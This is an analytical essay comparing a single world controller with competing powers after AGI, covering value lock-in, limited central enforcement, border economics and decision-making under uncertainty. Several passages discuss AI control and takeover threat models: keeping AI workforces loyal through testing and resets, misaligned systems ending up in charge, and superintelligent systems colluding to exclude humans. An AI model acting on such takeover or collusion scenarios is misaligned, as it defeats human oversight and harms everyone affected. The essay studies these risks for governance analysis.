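In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would remove the usual reasons why regimes end. They call a feature of the world "locked in" once the range of ways it might turn out in the long run has narrowed greatly.

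The first is to preserve the regime's goals. Writing records only a little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about new technology. A regime could instead store a whole mind that understands its goals and can judge new cases. It could keep copies in many places and correct errors by majority vote. If each of three copies is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

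The second step is to keep the AI workforce loyal. AI systems that learn on the job might slowly change their values, so the regime could test them often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and reset them to an earlier state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that keeps replacing its workers with fresh copies of one loyal model. A very cautious regime could ban the philosophy that might change its systems' values.

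Finally, the regime has to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. With uncontested military and economic power, it could assign an AI watcher to every person and keep rivals from building weapons or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid and the second somewhat less certain. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

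A regime wouldn't need all of this on its first day. Forethought describes leaders who are secure for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the chance stayed at 10% per period, they would almost certainly lose power eventually.

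The evidence from present-day dictatorships is less impressive. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that dissidents are rare, so a system built to detect them mostly flags innocent people. If it is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, it will flag about 10,000 innocent ones. Raising the threshold for flagging someone reduces these false alarms but misses more threats. In China's Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about a banking scandal, and nationwide protests over pandemic controls followed later that year. In Iran, cameras used to detect unveiled women didn't prevent the mass protests of January 2026, which the regime survived by shooting people.

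That required people willing to shoot. In an October 2026 Journal of Democracy article on this "last-mile problem", Jie (Jason) Lian stresses that a ruler's enforcers can still shirk, disobey or defect. All of this is good evidence about regimes that depend on human police and workers. It is much weaker evidence about a regime whose soldiers are machines, because false alarms take little effort to handle when every citizen has a watcher, and angry citizens can't stop anything by refusing to work. I would use it to raise the estimated chance that a new singleton falls in its first decades, before it has automated everything.

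*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, predicting that "machine loyalty" won't be real loyalty, because autonomous AI agents will develop in ways that no regime can control. That would be bad for dictators, but it wouldn't necessarily restore a world of many powers. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody learns to align AGI, misaligned systems will probably end up in charge.

### Why lock-in cuts both ways

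Suppose a singleton would normally collapse halfway through the future, after which rivals would take over and achieve 0.45. Lock-in would prevent the collapse:

| Controller | Collapses halfway | Locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Good (achieves 1) | 0.725 | 1 |
| Wrong values (achieves 0.20) | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| Average, with p at 10% | 0.365 | 0.28 |

Permanence is worth a lot if the controller is good, but in the running example it lowers the average, because nine in ten controllers are bad and the world would be better off losing them. It raises the average only if p is above about 31%, the same threshold above which the singleton would do better than the rivals who replace it. Permanence therefore doesn't compensate for the risk of centralization.

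A regime could also lock in less. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It could permanently protect basic rights while leaving most other questions open. That would prevent some of the worst outcomes without requiring the founders to be right about everything.

### What waiting is worth

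If a singleton might last forever, there is a strong case for choosing its controller slowly. Suppose a delay loses 5% of the future's value but raises the chance of a good controller from 10% to 40%. The singleton is then worth 0.95 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20), or 0.49, instead of 0.28. Waiting would still be better if the delay lost up to 46% of the future's value. With a 5% loss, the delay only has to raise the chance of a good controller from 10% to about 12% to be worthwhile.

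If the only loss comes from the risk of a war that destroys everything, the cumulative risk reaches 5% in nearly seven years at 0.76% a year, or in about fifty years at 0.1% a year.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve the candidates. Say the rivals would achieve 0.45, and a delay would reveal whether the likely controller is good. People could then centralize only if it is, which happens in one case out of ten. After the 5% loss from taking control, the expected value is 0.48, which is better than either centralizing now or never centralizing. Waiting helps because a divided world can usually centralize later, but locked-in centralization can't be reversed.

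MacAskill argues for something similar, which he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best futures without having decided what they are. He thinks committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. MIRI's proposed halt is a more specific form of waiting. It would suspend frontier AI development until researchers could justify resuming it, which might take decades. This would mostly reduce the chance that the controller is a misaligned machine.

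### When the chance may not come again

All of this assumes the opportunity will still exist. A peaceful merger might be possible only while no power is far ahead, since a country that expects to win has little reason to share. Forethought expects even a small lead in AI to grow quickly into a decisive one. *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* finds it implausible that several groups could hold such an advantage in turn without any of them using it to entrench itself. A single controller may therefore emerge even if the world doesn't choose one.

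The chance to enforce a halt could also disappear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that training frontier AI currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects fairly easy to detect and sabotage. If that changed, rivals could arm in secret, and a later attempt to centralize would have lower a and higher k₂.

How much this matters depends on what happens if the opportunity disappears. If the rivals would then lose 80% of what they could have achieved, waiting for the better controller beats centralizing immediately only if the opportunity has at least a 44% chance of surviving the delay. If the coup leader from earlier would take over instead, that chance must be at least 51%. But if the rivals would get along tolerably and achieve 0.45, losing the opportunity does no harm, because 0.45 is better than the 0.28 from centralizing immediately.

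The leader is under the most pressure to hurry. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, if the rival is 15 days behind, an attack takes ten days and the rival needs three days to defend itself, the leader can wait at most eight days before attacking. After that, the rival is safe. Eight days is very little time to improve p, so a leader who acts before the deadline will install whichever controller is ready.

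## Testing limited central enforcement as a third option

A country with a short lead could use it to help set up a common authority rather than to rule the world. The authority would stop wars and threats but leave each power free to use its own share of resources as it likes. A singleton that is better than unregulated rivals may still be worse than this arrangement.

By Bostrom's definition, the authority might itself be a singleton, since nobody could overrule it. But its controller wouldn't decide how the powers use most galaxies, so S doesn't measure its value. Let c′ be the share of B that conflict still takes under the authority. Let e be the cost of enforcement on the value scale, including useful projects that the authority bans by mistake. The future is then worth

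(1 − c′)B − e

In the running example, unregulated rivals who lose half of B to conflict get a future worth 0.30. An authority that cuts the loss to 10% of B, but itself reduces the future's value by 0.05, raises this to 0.49. A singleton needs a 12.5% chance of a good controller to match unregulated rivals and a 36% chance to match rivals under enforcement. Someone who puts that chance at 20% values the singleton at 0.36, so they should prefer it to unregulated rivalry but prefer limited enforcement to both.

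### What the authority has to achieve

If the rivals would mostly get along anyway, the authority isn't worth its cost. It improves on leaving them alone only if

c > c′ + e/B

In this example the threshold is about 18%, so rivals who would lose only 15% to conflict are better off without it.

The saving from central enforcement can be large. *National Borders, Conflict and Peace* (Spolaore 2009) models three equal states that divide land in proportion to their weapons. Each spends half its output on weapons and gets a third of the land, the same share it would get if all three disarmed and divided the land equally. Disarming together would double their consumption, but none can trust the others to disarm without an outside enforcer. The enforcer could charge almost half of their output and still leave them better off.

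Stopping threats may be worth even more than stopping arms races. If w, the harm per unit of resources, is 10, executed threats that used 1% of all resources would reduce value in the running example by 0.106. An authority that only prevented these threats would therefore be worth having even if it reduced value by up to that amount in other ways. If the threats wasted resources but did no further harm, preventing them would be worth only 0.006. Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent executed threats even if that means giving up other things of value.

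It is less clear what the authority should do about cruelty that threatens nobody else. In an earlier example, cruel powers held 1% of all resources and lowered B from 0.60 to 0.494. If the authority left them alone, the future would be worth 0.39 instead of 0.49. Banning cruelty would recover the difference, but the authority would have to define cruelty and send inspectors everywhere, which would make it far more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

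### Whether the powers would agree to it

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a ban on threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone, and their doubt applies to this authority too. One reason for doubt follows from Forethought's point that the result of bargaining depends on how powerful the parties are and on what happens if they don't agree. If Alice profits from threatening to mistreat animals that Bob cares about, she will want payment for giving that up, and the worse her threats are, the more she can ask, so she could use negotiations over the ban to extort Bob.

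Powers that threaten nobody might also refuse to join. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) describes three regions, North, Centre and South, that could save money by sharing a government. That government would follow the Centre's preferences, because its voters are in the middle. Suppose sharing saves each region 60, but North and South each lose 80 from policies they dislike. The union produces a net gain of 20, but North and South would each be 20 worse off, so two of the three regions vote against it. If the Centre paid each of the others 25, all three would gain.

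But the Centre could stop paying once the others had joined, because taxes are much easier to change than borders. Spolaore gives the example of Bolzano, a German-speaking province of Italy. A 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria promised it more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. A world authority would have no outside state like Austria to hold it to such a promise. Its members could keep enough weapons to defend the bargain themselves, but they could also use those weapons on each other, so c′ would rise.

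Some members may be satisfied with few resources. Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views, and an authority could guarantee every member a minimum share like this. Members with linear views would still want far more and would be the hardest to keep from leaving.

The record of loose unions is mixed. Some scholars think federal arrangements made it easier for Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union to break up. In one model that Spolaore reviews, giving regions more autonomy makes them less likely to secede only when they already have a lot of it, and in a centralized state a little more autonomy can make secession more likely. If the central authority had almost no say in its members' internal affairs, they would already have enough autonomy for more of it to discourage secession. But in the same model, autonomy keeps a union together most reliably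 where force does little to decide borders, which is the condition the authority is supposed to create.

### If the enforcer takes over

An authority strong enough to stop every war may also be able to take everything. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it does, and that the outcome would be worth 0.28, the same as the running example's singleton. The expected value of limited enforcement then falls from 0.49 to 0.45.

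How much risk is tolerable depends on who would take over and on how badly the rivals would do without an enforcer. The coup leader from earlier, with a 1% chance of good values and a value overlap of 0.05, would achieve only about 0.06. These are the chances of capture at which limited enforcement is no better than leaving the rivals alone:

| Rivals' loss without an enforcer | Captured enforcer achieves 0.28 | Captured enforcer achieves 0.06 |
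|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 34% | 45% | 22% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |

The authority can be worth setting up even with quite a high risk of capture if the rivals would lose half of B, but almost any risk of capture is too much if they would lose only a fifth.

Comparing the authority with a singleton gives a different answer. The authority is at least as good as a singleton at any chance of capture below 100% if the captor would be no worse than the ruler people would otherwise install, because capture would only lead to what the singleton would have delivered from the start. If the captor would be the coup leader, the authority is better than the running example's singleton as long as the chance of capture is below 49%.

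The 20% risk makes a singleton easier to justify only if the proposed ruler is more likely to be good than the captor. Matching 0.45 takes a 31% chance of a good controller instead of 36%, but if the same sort of person would end up in charge either way, the requirement stays at 36%.

The people who run the authority may want it to grow. Spolaore considers rulers who keep any taxes left over after running the government. Such a ruler prefers one large state to several small ones, even if his subjects would be happier apart, because he pays for only one government and keeps the savings. In the more general models he cites, rulers still prefer oversized states as long as they can survive with the support of less than half the population. An authority that needs the consent of most of its members should therefore be less inclined to expand than one that answers to its founder.

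The chance of capture grows over time. A 20% chance over a century is about 0.22% a year, and at that rate the chance over a thousand years is 89%. Someone who expects most of the future's value to come much later needs a reason to think the yearly risk will fall.

The authority could also collapse. Say there is a 40% chance that it works, a 20% chance of capture and a 40% chance that it collapses, leaving rivals who lose half of B. The attempt is then worth 0.37, still better than the 0.30 from never trying, because neither failure is much worse than the world without an enforcer. But if a collapse would start a war that destroyed 80% of B, the attempt would be worth 0.30, the same as never trying. Members who had disarmed because they relied on the authority could face such a war.

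### What the economics of borders can add

Economists have studied the related question of how many countries there should be. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, weigh the savings from large countries against the disadvantage of putting people who want different things under one government. They find that the world usually ends up with more countries than is efficient, and that democracy and economic integration increase the number.

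A later version, Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, adds conflict. People are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and their position stands for both where they live and what policies they want. Each country has one government, located in the middle, which costs K however many people it serves. A person loses D for each unit of distance from the government. People also meet at random, and when two foreigners come into conflict over resources, the one whose country has more weapons gets the larger share. Let F be the probability of conflict multiplied by the resources each person has at stake. (These letters replace some of the paper's own, which already mean something else here.) With N equal countries, the average cost per person is

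NK + D/(4N) + (F/2)(1 − 1/N)

The first term pays for N governments. The second is the cost of distance, since the average person is a quarter of a country's length from the government. The third is spending on weapons, which is zero if there is only one country. The N that makes the total smallest is the efficient number of countries:

N = √[(D − 2F)/(4K)]

If 2F is at least as large as D, the efficient number is one. But if people vote on borders, the number they choose is √[(D − F)/(2K)], which is larger. Going from ten countries to eleven brings the average person 1/440 closer to a government, but brings the median voter 1/220 closer. Majorities therefore vote for new countries that cost people more in total than they gain. With D at 4 and K at 0.01, to the nearest whole number:

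| Conflict stake (F) | Efficient number | Number voters choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |

Even in the dangerous world of the last row, a single government may not be the best option. The loss per person is 1.10 with ten countries and 1.01 with a world state. But an authority that ended the arms race and kept the ten countries would reduce the loss to 0.20 plus its own expenses, so the world state would be better only if those expenses were above 0.81. The world state's advantage over the ten countries comes entirely from peace, and it is achieved with a large loss of variety.

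That lesson carries over to the choice between a singleton and many powers, but the formula mostly doesn't. It adds up how satisfied people are with their governments, which is roughly what an assessor who averages over everyone's values would want to measure. But an assessor with one demanding standard could find a world of perfectly satisfied citizens almost worthless. The model also assumes that conflict does no harm beyond the spending on weapons, that any two foreigners are equally likely to clash, and that there are no alliances. AI could also make governments very cheap to run. If K fell by a factor of 100, the efficient number of countries in a peaceful world would rise from 10 to 100.

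A less obvious result does carry over. When conflict becomes less likely, people need a large country's protection less, so countries break up, and the extra borders can increase total conflict. Suppose there are two equal blocs, and a meeting between citizens of different blocs has a 40% chance of ending in conflict. Half of all meetings are between foreigners, so 20% of all meetings end in conflict. If the chance falls to 25% but the blocs split into ten equal countries, 90% of meetings are between foreigners, and 22.5% of all meetings end in conflict. Spolaore and Alesina (2005) similarly show that better defined international property rights may lead to breakups and more local conflicts.

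An assessor should therefore estimate c′ for the number of powers that would exist under the authority, which may be larger than the number that founded it. If the authority prevents nearly all violence, extra powers do little harm and may raise B by adding values. But if the authority only makes violence somewhat rarer, the breakups could cancel much of its benefit.

According to *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004), large countries are better at policies where one region's choices affect others, which suggests centralizing those policies. The European Union has a common fisheries policy, for example, because countries that set their own rules would overfish. By that test, the common authority should control weapons and threats but leave each power to arrange its own cities. Alesina and colleagues also argue that small countries can prosper when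 trade is free, so an authority that kept trade open would remove another reason to merge.

### Which inputs recent proposals would change

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 proposal to halt frontier AI development is a form of limited enforcement aimed at one technology. The halt would mainly raise p, by making it less likely that a misaligned machine ends up in control, and lower the losses from racing in the early decades. Its e is what the world loses by getting the benefits of AI later. Inspectors could enforce it by monitoring the advanced chips that training depends on, without an army in every country, which should keep the risk of capture low. But a halt doesn't settle how the powers will treat each other after it ends, so it may do little to reduce long-run conflict losses.

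Governments could use the same dependence on chips to police one another, by sabotaging any project that looked like a bid for control. There would then be no central enforcer to capture. But each government would have to judge for itself whether a rival's data centre was a threat, and a mistaken attack would count toward the conflict loss.

Better verification would lower both c′ and e, because members could trust a treaty with fewer inspectors. But c′ might not fall to zero, because inspection software can secretly help one side cheat, as in the earlier example.

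Forethought's 2026 proposal for a government that can tax people to fund moral public goods would give the authority more to do. If shared projects raised B from 0.60 to 0.75, with c′ and e unchanged, the future would be worth 0.625 before allowing for capture. But people would also have more reason to try to capture an authority that can tax everyone. The broader authority is better than a narrow one with a 20% chance of capture as long as its own chance of capture stays below about 51%.

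The surrogate goals that Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested in 2026 need no authority. They would not change the number of executed threats, but they would lower w, which would fall to zero if every threat burned money instead of hurting anyone.

### Defence without an enforcer

Some people would rather put effort into making attacks fail than into building an enforcer. They want AI power to stay distributed among many developers, governments and citizens while defensive technology improves, so that no single failure or takeover can bring everything down.

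Parts of this exist already. Engineers can build software from isolated components, each with only the access its task requires, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't reach the rest. A mathematical proof shows that the operating-system kernel seL4 enforces this isolation, and autonomous vehicles running seL4 withstood a hacking challenge from DARPA, the American military's research agency. AI systems could search for flaws continuously and patch them before attackers exploit them. They could also find and negotiate deals for the people they represent, which would raise B and lower c.

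Distributing power among several AI systems could also leave humans with some influence. If two superintelligent systems were evenly matched, humans might decide the outcome by siding with one, despite being much weaker. Systems of unrelated design might be less likely to collude, so people could use one to check another. But more systems mean a greater chance that at least one is dangerous, and two evenly matched systems might prefer to make a deal that excludes humans.

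In the contest model, strong defences lower r, which measures how much relative military effort affects who wins. Ten equal powers that contest half of all resources waste 45% of the total when r is 1, but only 9% when r is 0.2. If the only loss is 0.05 for the defensive technology, the rivals in the running example achieve 0.50, which is better than the 0.45 from an enforcer with a 20% chance of capture.

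But strong defences don't stop executed threats. A power that wants to extort its neighbours can mistreat minds on its own territory, behind the same defences that keep everyone safe from invasion. If executed threats used 1% of all resources and w were 10, distributed defence would be worth 0.39, and an enforcer that prevented those threats would be better. The two options are equally good when threats would use a little under 0.5% of resources.

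## Handling uncertainty and checking for mistakes

Nobody can estimate to within half a percentage point the share of resources that executed threats would use, and most of the other inputs are at least as uncertain. An assessor can use ranges instead of single guesses to see how much her conclusion depends on these inputs.

### What a range changes

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which asks why we see no aliens in a galaxy with so many stars, shows how misleading a single best guess can be. In its toy example, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 10⁴³.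 Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

The average number of civilizations is 100 either way, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. Likewise, if the inputs to our formulas are independent, using ranges doesn't change the expected value of either future, but it does show how often the conclusion would be wrong. Suppose the conflict loss in the running example is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80%. The average loss is 40%, so the rivals are worth 0.36 on average, compared with 0.28 for the singleton. But there is a one-in-three chance that the loss exceeds 53%, which would make the singleton better.

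A single estimate has to be the average of the range, which may be far from its middle. If the chance of a good controller is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, the average is about 5%, though someone might settle on 1 in 100 as the middle. In the running example, using 5% instead of 1% lowers the break-even loss from 65% to 60%.

### Average the values, not the break-even points

Suppose there is a 10% chance that people's values converge and a 90% chance that they don't:

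| | Singleton (S) | Peaceful rivals (B) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values converge (10%) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 11% |
| Values don't converge (90%) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Average of the column | 0.089 | 0.117 | 61% |

The break-even loss is 24%, not 61%. It is calculated from the average values of the two futures, which are 0.089 for the singleton and 0.117 for the rivals before conflict losses. If conflict would destroy 40% of the rivals' value in both cases, they would be worth 0.070 on average, which is less than the singleton, but anyone who used the 61% would choose the rivals.

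An average of the break-even points should weight each case by its share of what peaceful rivals would achieve on average. The case where values converge accounts for about 77% of that, so its break-even point of 11% should get 77% of the weight. Weighting by probability alone would give the case without convergence nine times as much weight, because it is nine times as likely, even though very little is at stake in it.

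With the same 40% loss, the rivals would do better in nine cases out of ten, with a value of 0.018 against the singleton's 0.01. In the tenth, the singleton would do better, with 0.80 against the rivals' 0.54, and this gain is larger than its losses in the other nine combined. The singleton can therefore have the higher expected value even when there is a 90% chance that the rivals are better.

Health economists face the same problem when they don't know exactly what a treatment costs or how well it works. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) concludes that they should divide the average cost by the average effect, because averaging the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. A blog post, *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally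 likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, or one per $100, but averaging the cost per life over the three cases gives about $3,400.

According to a later addition to the post, the right average depends on what the decision-maker holds fixed. If saving one life costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990 with equal chances, a donor who saves one life whatever it costs spends $1,000 on average. A donor who spends a fixed $6,000 on repeating the programme saves about 203 lives on average, at under $30 each. Our comparison needs a fixed value scale, so that 0.1 means the same amount in every scenario. Break-even losses aren't on a fixed scale, because each is a share of its own scenario's B.

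Keeping the scale fixed is much harder if the scenarios differ in which moral view is correct. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* considers someone who thinks a certain unpleasant experience matters either twice as much as a certain frustrated preference or half as much, with equal chances. Measured in units of the preference, the experience is worth 1.25 on average. Measured in units of the experience, the preference is also worth 1.25, so each seems to matter more than the other. The essay argues that we can avoid this when comparing people with other animals by using human welfare as the unit, because we know its value from our own experience. It finds this argument less convincing for moral theories that base value on different things. Tomasik's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, goes further and argues that any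 such comparison between moral theories is arbitrary. An assessor can avoid the problem by averaging over possible outcomes separately under each moral standard and reporting each result.

### When inputs move together

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, peaceful rivals would achieve 0.8 and conflict takes 20% of it, leaving 0.64. In the other, they would achieve 0.4 and conflict takes 80%, leaving 0.08. The rivals are worth 0.36 on average. An assessor who averages the inputs first gets a B of 0.6 and a conflict loss of 50%, so she values the rivals at 0.30 and wrongly prefers a singleton worth 0.33.

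The correct formula is

average of (1 − c)B = (1 − average c) × (average B) − covariance of c and B

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In this case, c is 0.3 above its average when B is 0.2 below its average, and 0.3 below when B is 0.2 above, so the covariance is −0.06. Subtracting it from 0.30, the product of the averages, gives the rivals a value of 0.36. If the high loss came with the high B, the rivals would be worth only 0.24, and multiplying the averages would overestimate their value.

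*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) finds this kind of mistake in a published estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. The estimate multiplies the expected number of catastrophes per century by the number of future life-years that each would destroy. But a future with more catastrophes is likely to be shorter, so each catastrophe would destroy fewer life-years. Thorstad argues that the two numbers have to be modelled together.

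Several links between B and c seem likely, and they don't all favour the same side. Powers that are good at making agreements should both trade more and fight less, so B would be high when c is low. Multiplying averages would then underrate the rivals. But having more powers could raise B by adding values and also raise c by adding conflicts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a hint of this in war games between language models. Wars were more common in the version with more players, and more than one player attacked in 51 of the 65 wars there, compared with 27 of 52 in the two-player version. Some of that difference arises because a larger group has more pairs of players who could attack at the same time. Language models in a short game are also weak evidence about how superintelligent powers would behave.

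For the reasons Althaus and Baumann give, violence may also produce worse rulers. Suppose the running example's singleton would achieve 0.38 in a peaceful world, where conflict takes 20%, and 0.18 in a violent one, where it takes 60%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the singleton's average is still 0.28. The rivals do better in both worlds, with 0.48 in the peaceful one and 0.24 in the violent one. But someone who compared the rivals' 0.24 with the singleton's average, instead of with the 0.18 it would achieve in the violent world, would wrongly conclude that centralizing is better there.

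Other links matter less. Suppose p is 18% when v is 0.35 and 2% when v is 0.05, and the two cases are equally likely. Treating p and v as independent gives an S of 0.28, but the correct figure is 0.268.

Thorstad's larger complaint about the biosecurity estimate is that it ignores every other way humanity could die out. In one version of the model, adding a 20% risk of extinction per century raises the cost of saving a year of life from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000. In our comparison, an unrelated risk that threatens both futures equally cancels out of S/B, so the break-even loss doesn't change, but the difference in value between the futures shrinks. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of ending either future, a singleton that was better by 0.15 would be better by only 0.075. The earlier assessor, who required an advantage of at least 0.10 to accept rule without consent, would then reject it.

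### Disliking risk

Scores based on the value scale defined at the start already reflect an assessor's caution, because they come from her choices between gambles. If she prefers a guaranteed future to a coin toss with the same score, she should have given the guaranteed future a higher score. Marking the singleton down again for being a gamble would count her caution twice.

An adjustment makes sense if her scores measure an amount of something, such as total wellbeing as a share of the maximum. Suppose they do, and her utility is the square root of that amount. The singleton in the running example then has an expected utility of 0.1 × √1 + 0.9 × √0.20, or about 0.50, the same as she would get from a guaranteed total of 0.25. If the rivals' outcome is certain, the break-even loss rises from 53% to 58%.

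Risk aversion also favours the singleton if the rivals are the bigger gamble. Suppose the rivals have an even chance of lasting peace, worth 0.60, and of a war that leaves nothing. Their average of 0.30 is better than the singleton's 0.28, but with square-root utility the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 0.15. If conflict is all or nothing, the break-even loss falls to 35%. A risk-averse person who fears a single ruinous war should therefore lean towards centralization, especially if the singleton would be a dull but predictable world republic.

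Some theories of risk aversion adjust the probabilities instead, giving more weight to worse outcomes. *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of choosing between two bird reserves, one with a certain 10 new species and one with a 60% chance of 20 and a 40% chance of none. The gamble's average is 12, but many people would take the certain 10, and the essay accepts this as reasonable. Theories that give more weight to worse outcomes can allow this choice. For example, a rule could start from the worst outcome and add the possible gain multiplied by the square of its probability. The chance of 20 species would then count as 0.36 instead of 0.6, making the gamble worth 7.2, less than the certain 10.

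By that rule, the singleton in the running example is worth 0.20 + 0.1² × 0.80, or 0.208, and the break-even loss is 65%. A small chance of a cruel ruler makes a much bigger difference. With a 1% chance of a cruel ruler, an outcome valued at −10, the singleton's ordinary expected value was 0.178. The cautious rule lowers it to 0.005, so the rivals would be better even if they lost 99% of what they could achieve, as long as they posed no such risk.

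That much caution has consequences its supporters may not like. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew argues that people who accept longtermists' views about value should use a risk-sensitive decision theory, and that such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. A reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, objects that even strong risk aversion wouldn't justify this, because it might be better to reduce future risks directly. Likewise, an assessor whose result depends entirely on fear of a cruel ruler could look for ways to keep cruel people out of power before rejecting every kind of central government.

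Expected values may not exist. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, imagines life spreading into isolated clusters, each at least as likely to found another as to die out, with equal chances that the average cluster is good or bad. The chance of an enormous number of clusters then shrinks so slowly that the possible gains and the possible losses both add up to infinity, which leaves the average undefined. If there is any chance that this model is right, no option has an expected value. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of expected value theory can still compare options. We avoid the problem by assuming that there is a best attainable future, scored as 1, and that nothing is infinitely bad. That assumption fails if there is no limit to how much life could exist.

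### Why two assessors disagree

Analysts often change one input at a time to see which ones matter. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, for example, Muñoz Morán adds more realistic assumptions to a simple model and uses sensitivity analyses to find when reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The same method can also show why two people disagree.

Maya puts B at 0.3, p at 0.3 and v at 0.2. Her singleton is worth 0.44, so she prefers it even to rivals who never fight. Leo puts B at 0.8, p at 0.02 and v at 0.05. His singleton is worth 0.069, so he would tolerate a 91% conflict loss. Both set g at 1. These are their break-even losses after each adopts one of the other's inputs:

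| Input adopted from the other | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| None | Singleton ahead even at peace | 91% |
| Peaceful multipolar value (B) | 45% | 77% |
| Good controller probability (p) | 28% | 58% |
| Value overlap (v) | Singleton ahead even at peace | 73% |

B makes the biggest difference to Maya's result, and p makes the biggest difference to Leo's. We can compare their ratios of S to B to get an answer that doesn't depend on whose numbers we start from. Maya's ratio is 1.47 and Leo's is 0.086, a 17-fold difference. The gap in B accounts for a factor of 2.7. The effect of p depends on whether we change it before or after v, but averaging over the two orders gives a factor of 3.1 for p and 2.0 for v. The probability of a good controller, p, is therefore the largest source of disagreement, slightly ahead of B.

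If Maya and Leo both expect conflict to take 40%, they should argue about B first, although p contributes more to the gap between their ratios. If Leo is right about B, the rivals keep 0.48, which is better than the singleton even with Maya's estimates of p and v, so they could stop arguing about rulers. If Maya is right about B, the rivals keep only 0.18, and the singleton is better unless Leo is right about both p and v.

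Maya's and Leo's estimates also need explaining. If the rivals are the same sort of people as the ruler and value is linear, they should achieve S at peace without any trade. Maya's estimates put S at 0.44 but B at only 0.3, so she must think that rulers would be better people than the leaders of separate powers, or that dividing resources wastes something even in peacetime. Leo's powers would achieve 0.069 without trade, so trade or something else would have to multiply that by nearly twelve to reach his estimate of B.

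### A checklist for other people's calculations

Most mistakes in these comparisons leave a visible sign, so a reader can often find them without redoing the estimates:

| Mistake | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| An ideal ruler against realistic rivals | The ruler is wise and never faces a revolt, while the rivals have wars, arms races and bad leaders |
| Losses counted twice | B comes from a forecast of how the future will really go, and the calculation then subtracts conflict |
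| A standard changed midway | Any ruler who means well counts as "good" when estimating p, but g is the value of a nearly perfect one |
| A missing third option | The conclusion recommends a singleton after comparing it only with unrestrained rivals |
| A break-even point read as a forecast | The break-even loss appears as the expected loss, with no separate evidence about conflict |
| Averaged break-even points | There is an average percentage but no average S or B |
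| Ignored correlation | The text says that two inputs have a common cause, and the formula multiplies their averages |
| Caution counted twice | The scores come from choices between gambles, and the result includes a further penalty for risk |

A hypothetical memo says a wise ruler with a superintelligent adviser would achieve a value of 0.90. For the multipolar future, it starts with 0.10, the top of MacAskill's 5–10% range, and reduces that by 53% for conflict because "53% is the break-even loss". This leaves the rivals at 0.047, so the memo concludes that the ruler would be 19 times better.

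The 0.90 applies only if the ruler is wise. If there is a 5% chance of that and other rulers would achieve 0.01, the singleton is worth about 0.05. The 0.10 already includes losses from conflicts that humanity survives, so the memo shouldn't subtract them again. The 53% was never a prediction, and it comes from the running example's inputs, not the memo's. If the forecast behind the 0.10 mostly concerns worlds with many powers, and wars that kill everyone are unlikely, the rivals are worth roughly 0.10, about twice as much as the singleton. The memo also leaves out limited enforcement.

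A modest-looking number can also rest on an extreme assumption. Thorstad discusses Bostrom's argument that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, if humanity could otherwise last a billion years. Thorstad points out that even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving that long requires the risk per century to be below about two in a million, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. Claims about stable singletons need the same check. If a world government's risk of collapse is constant, giving it a 1% chance of lasting a billion years means assuming that the risk is no more than about one in two million per century.
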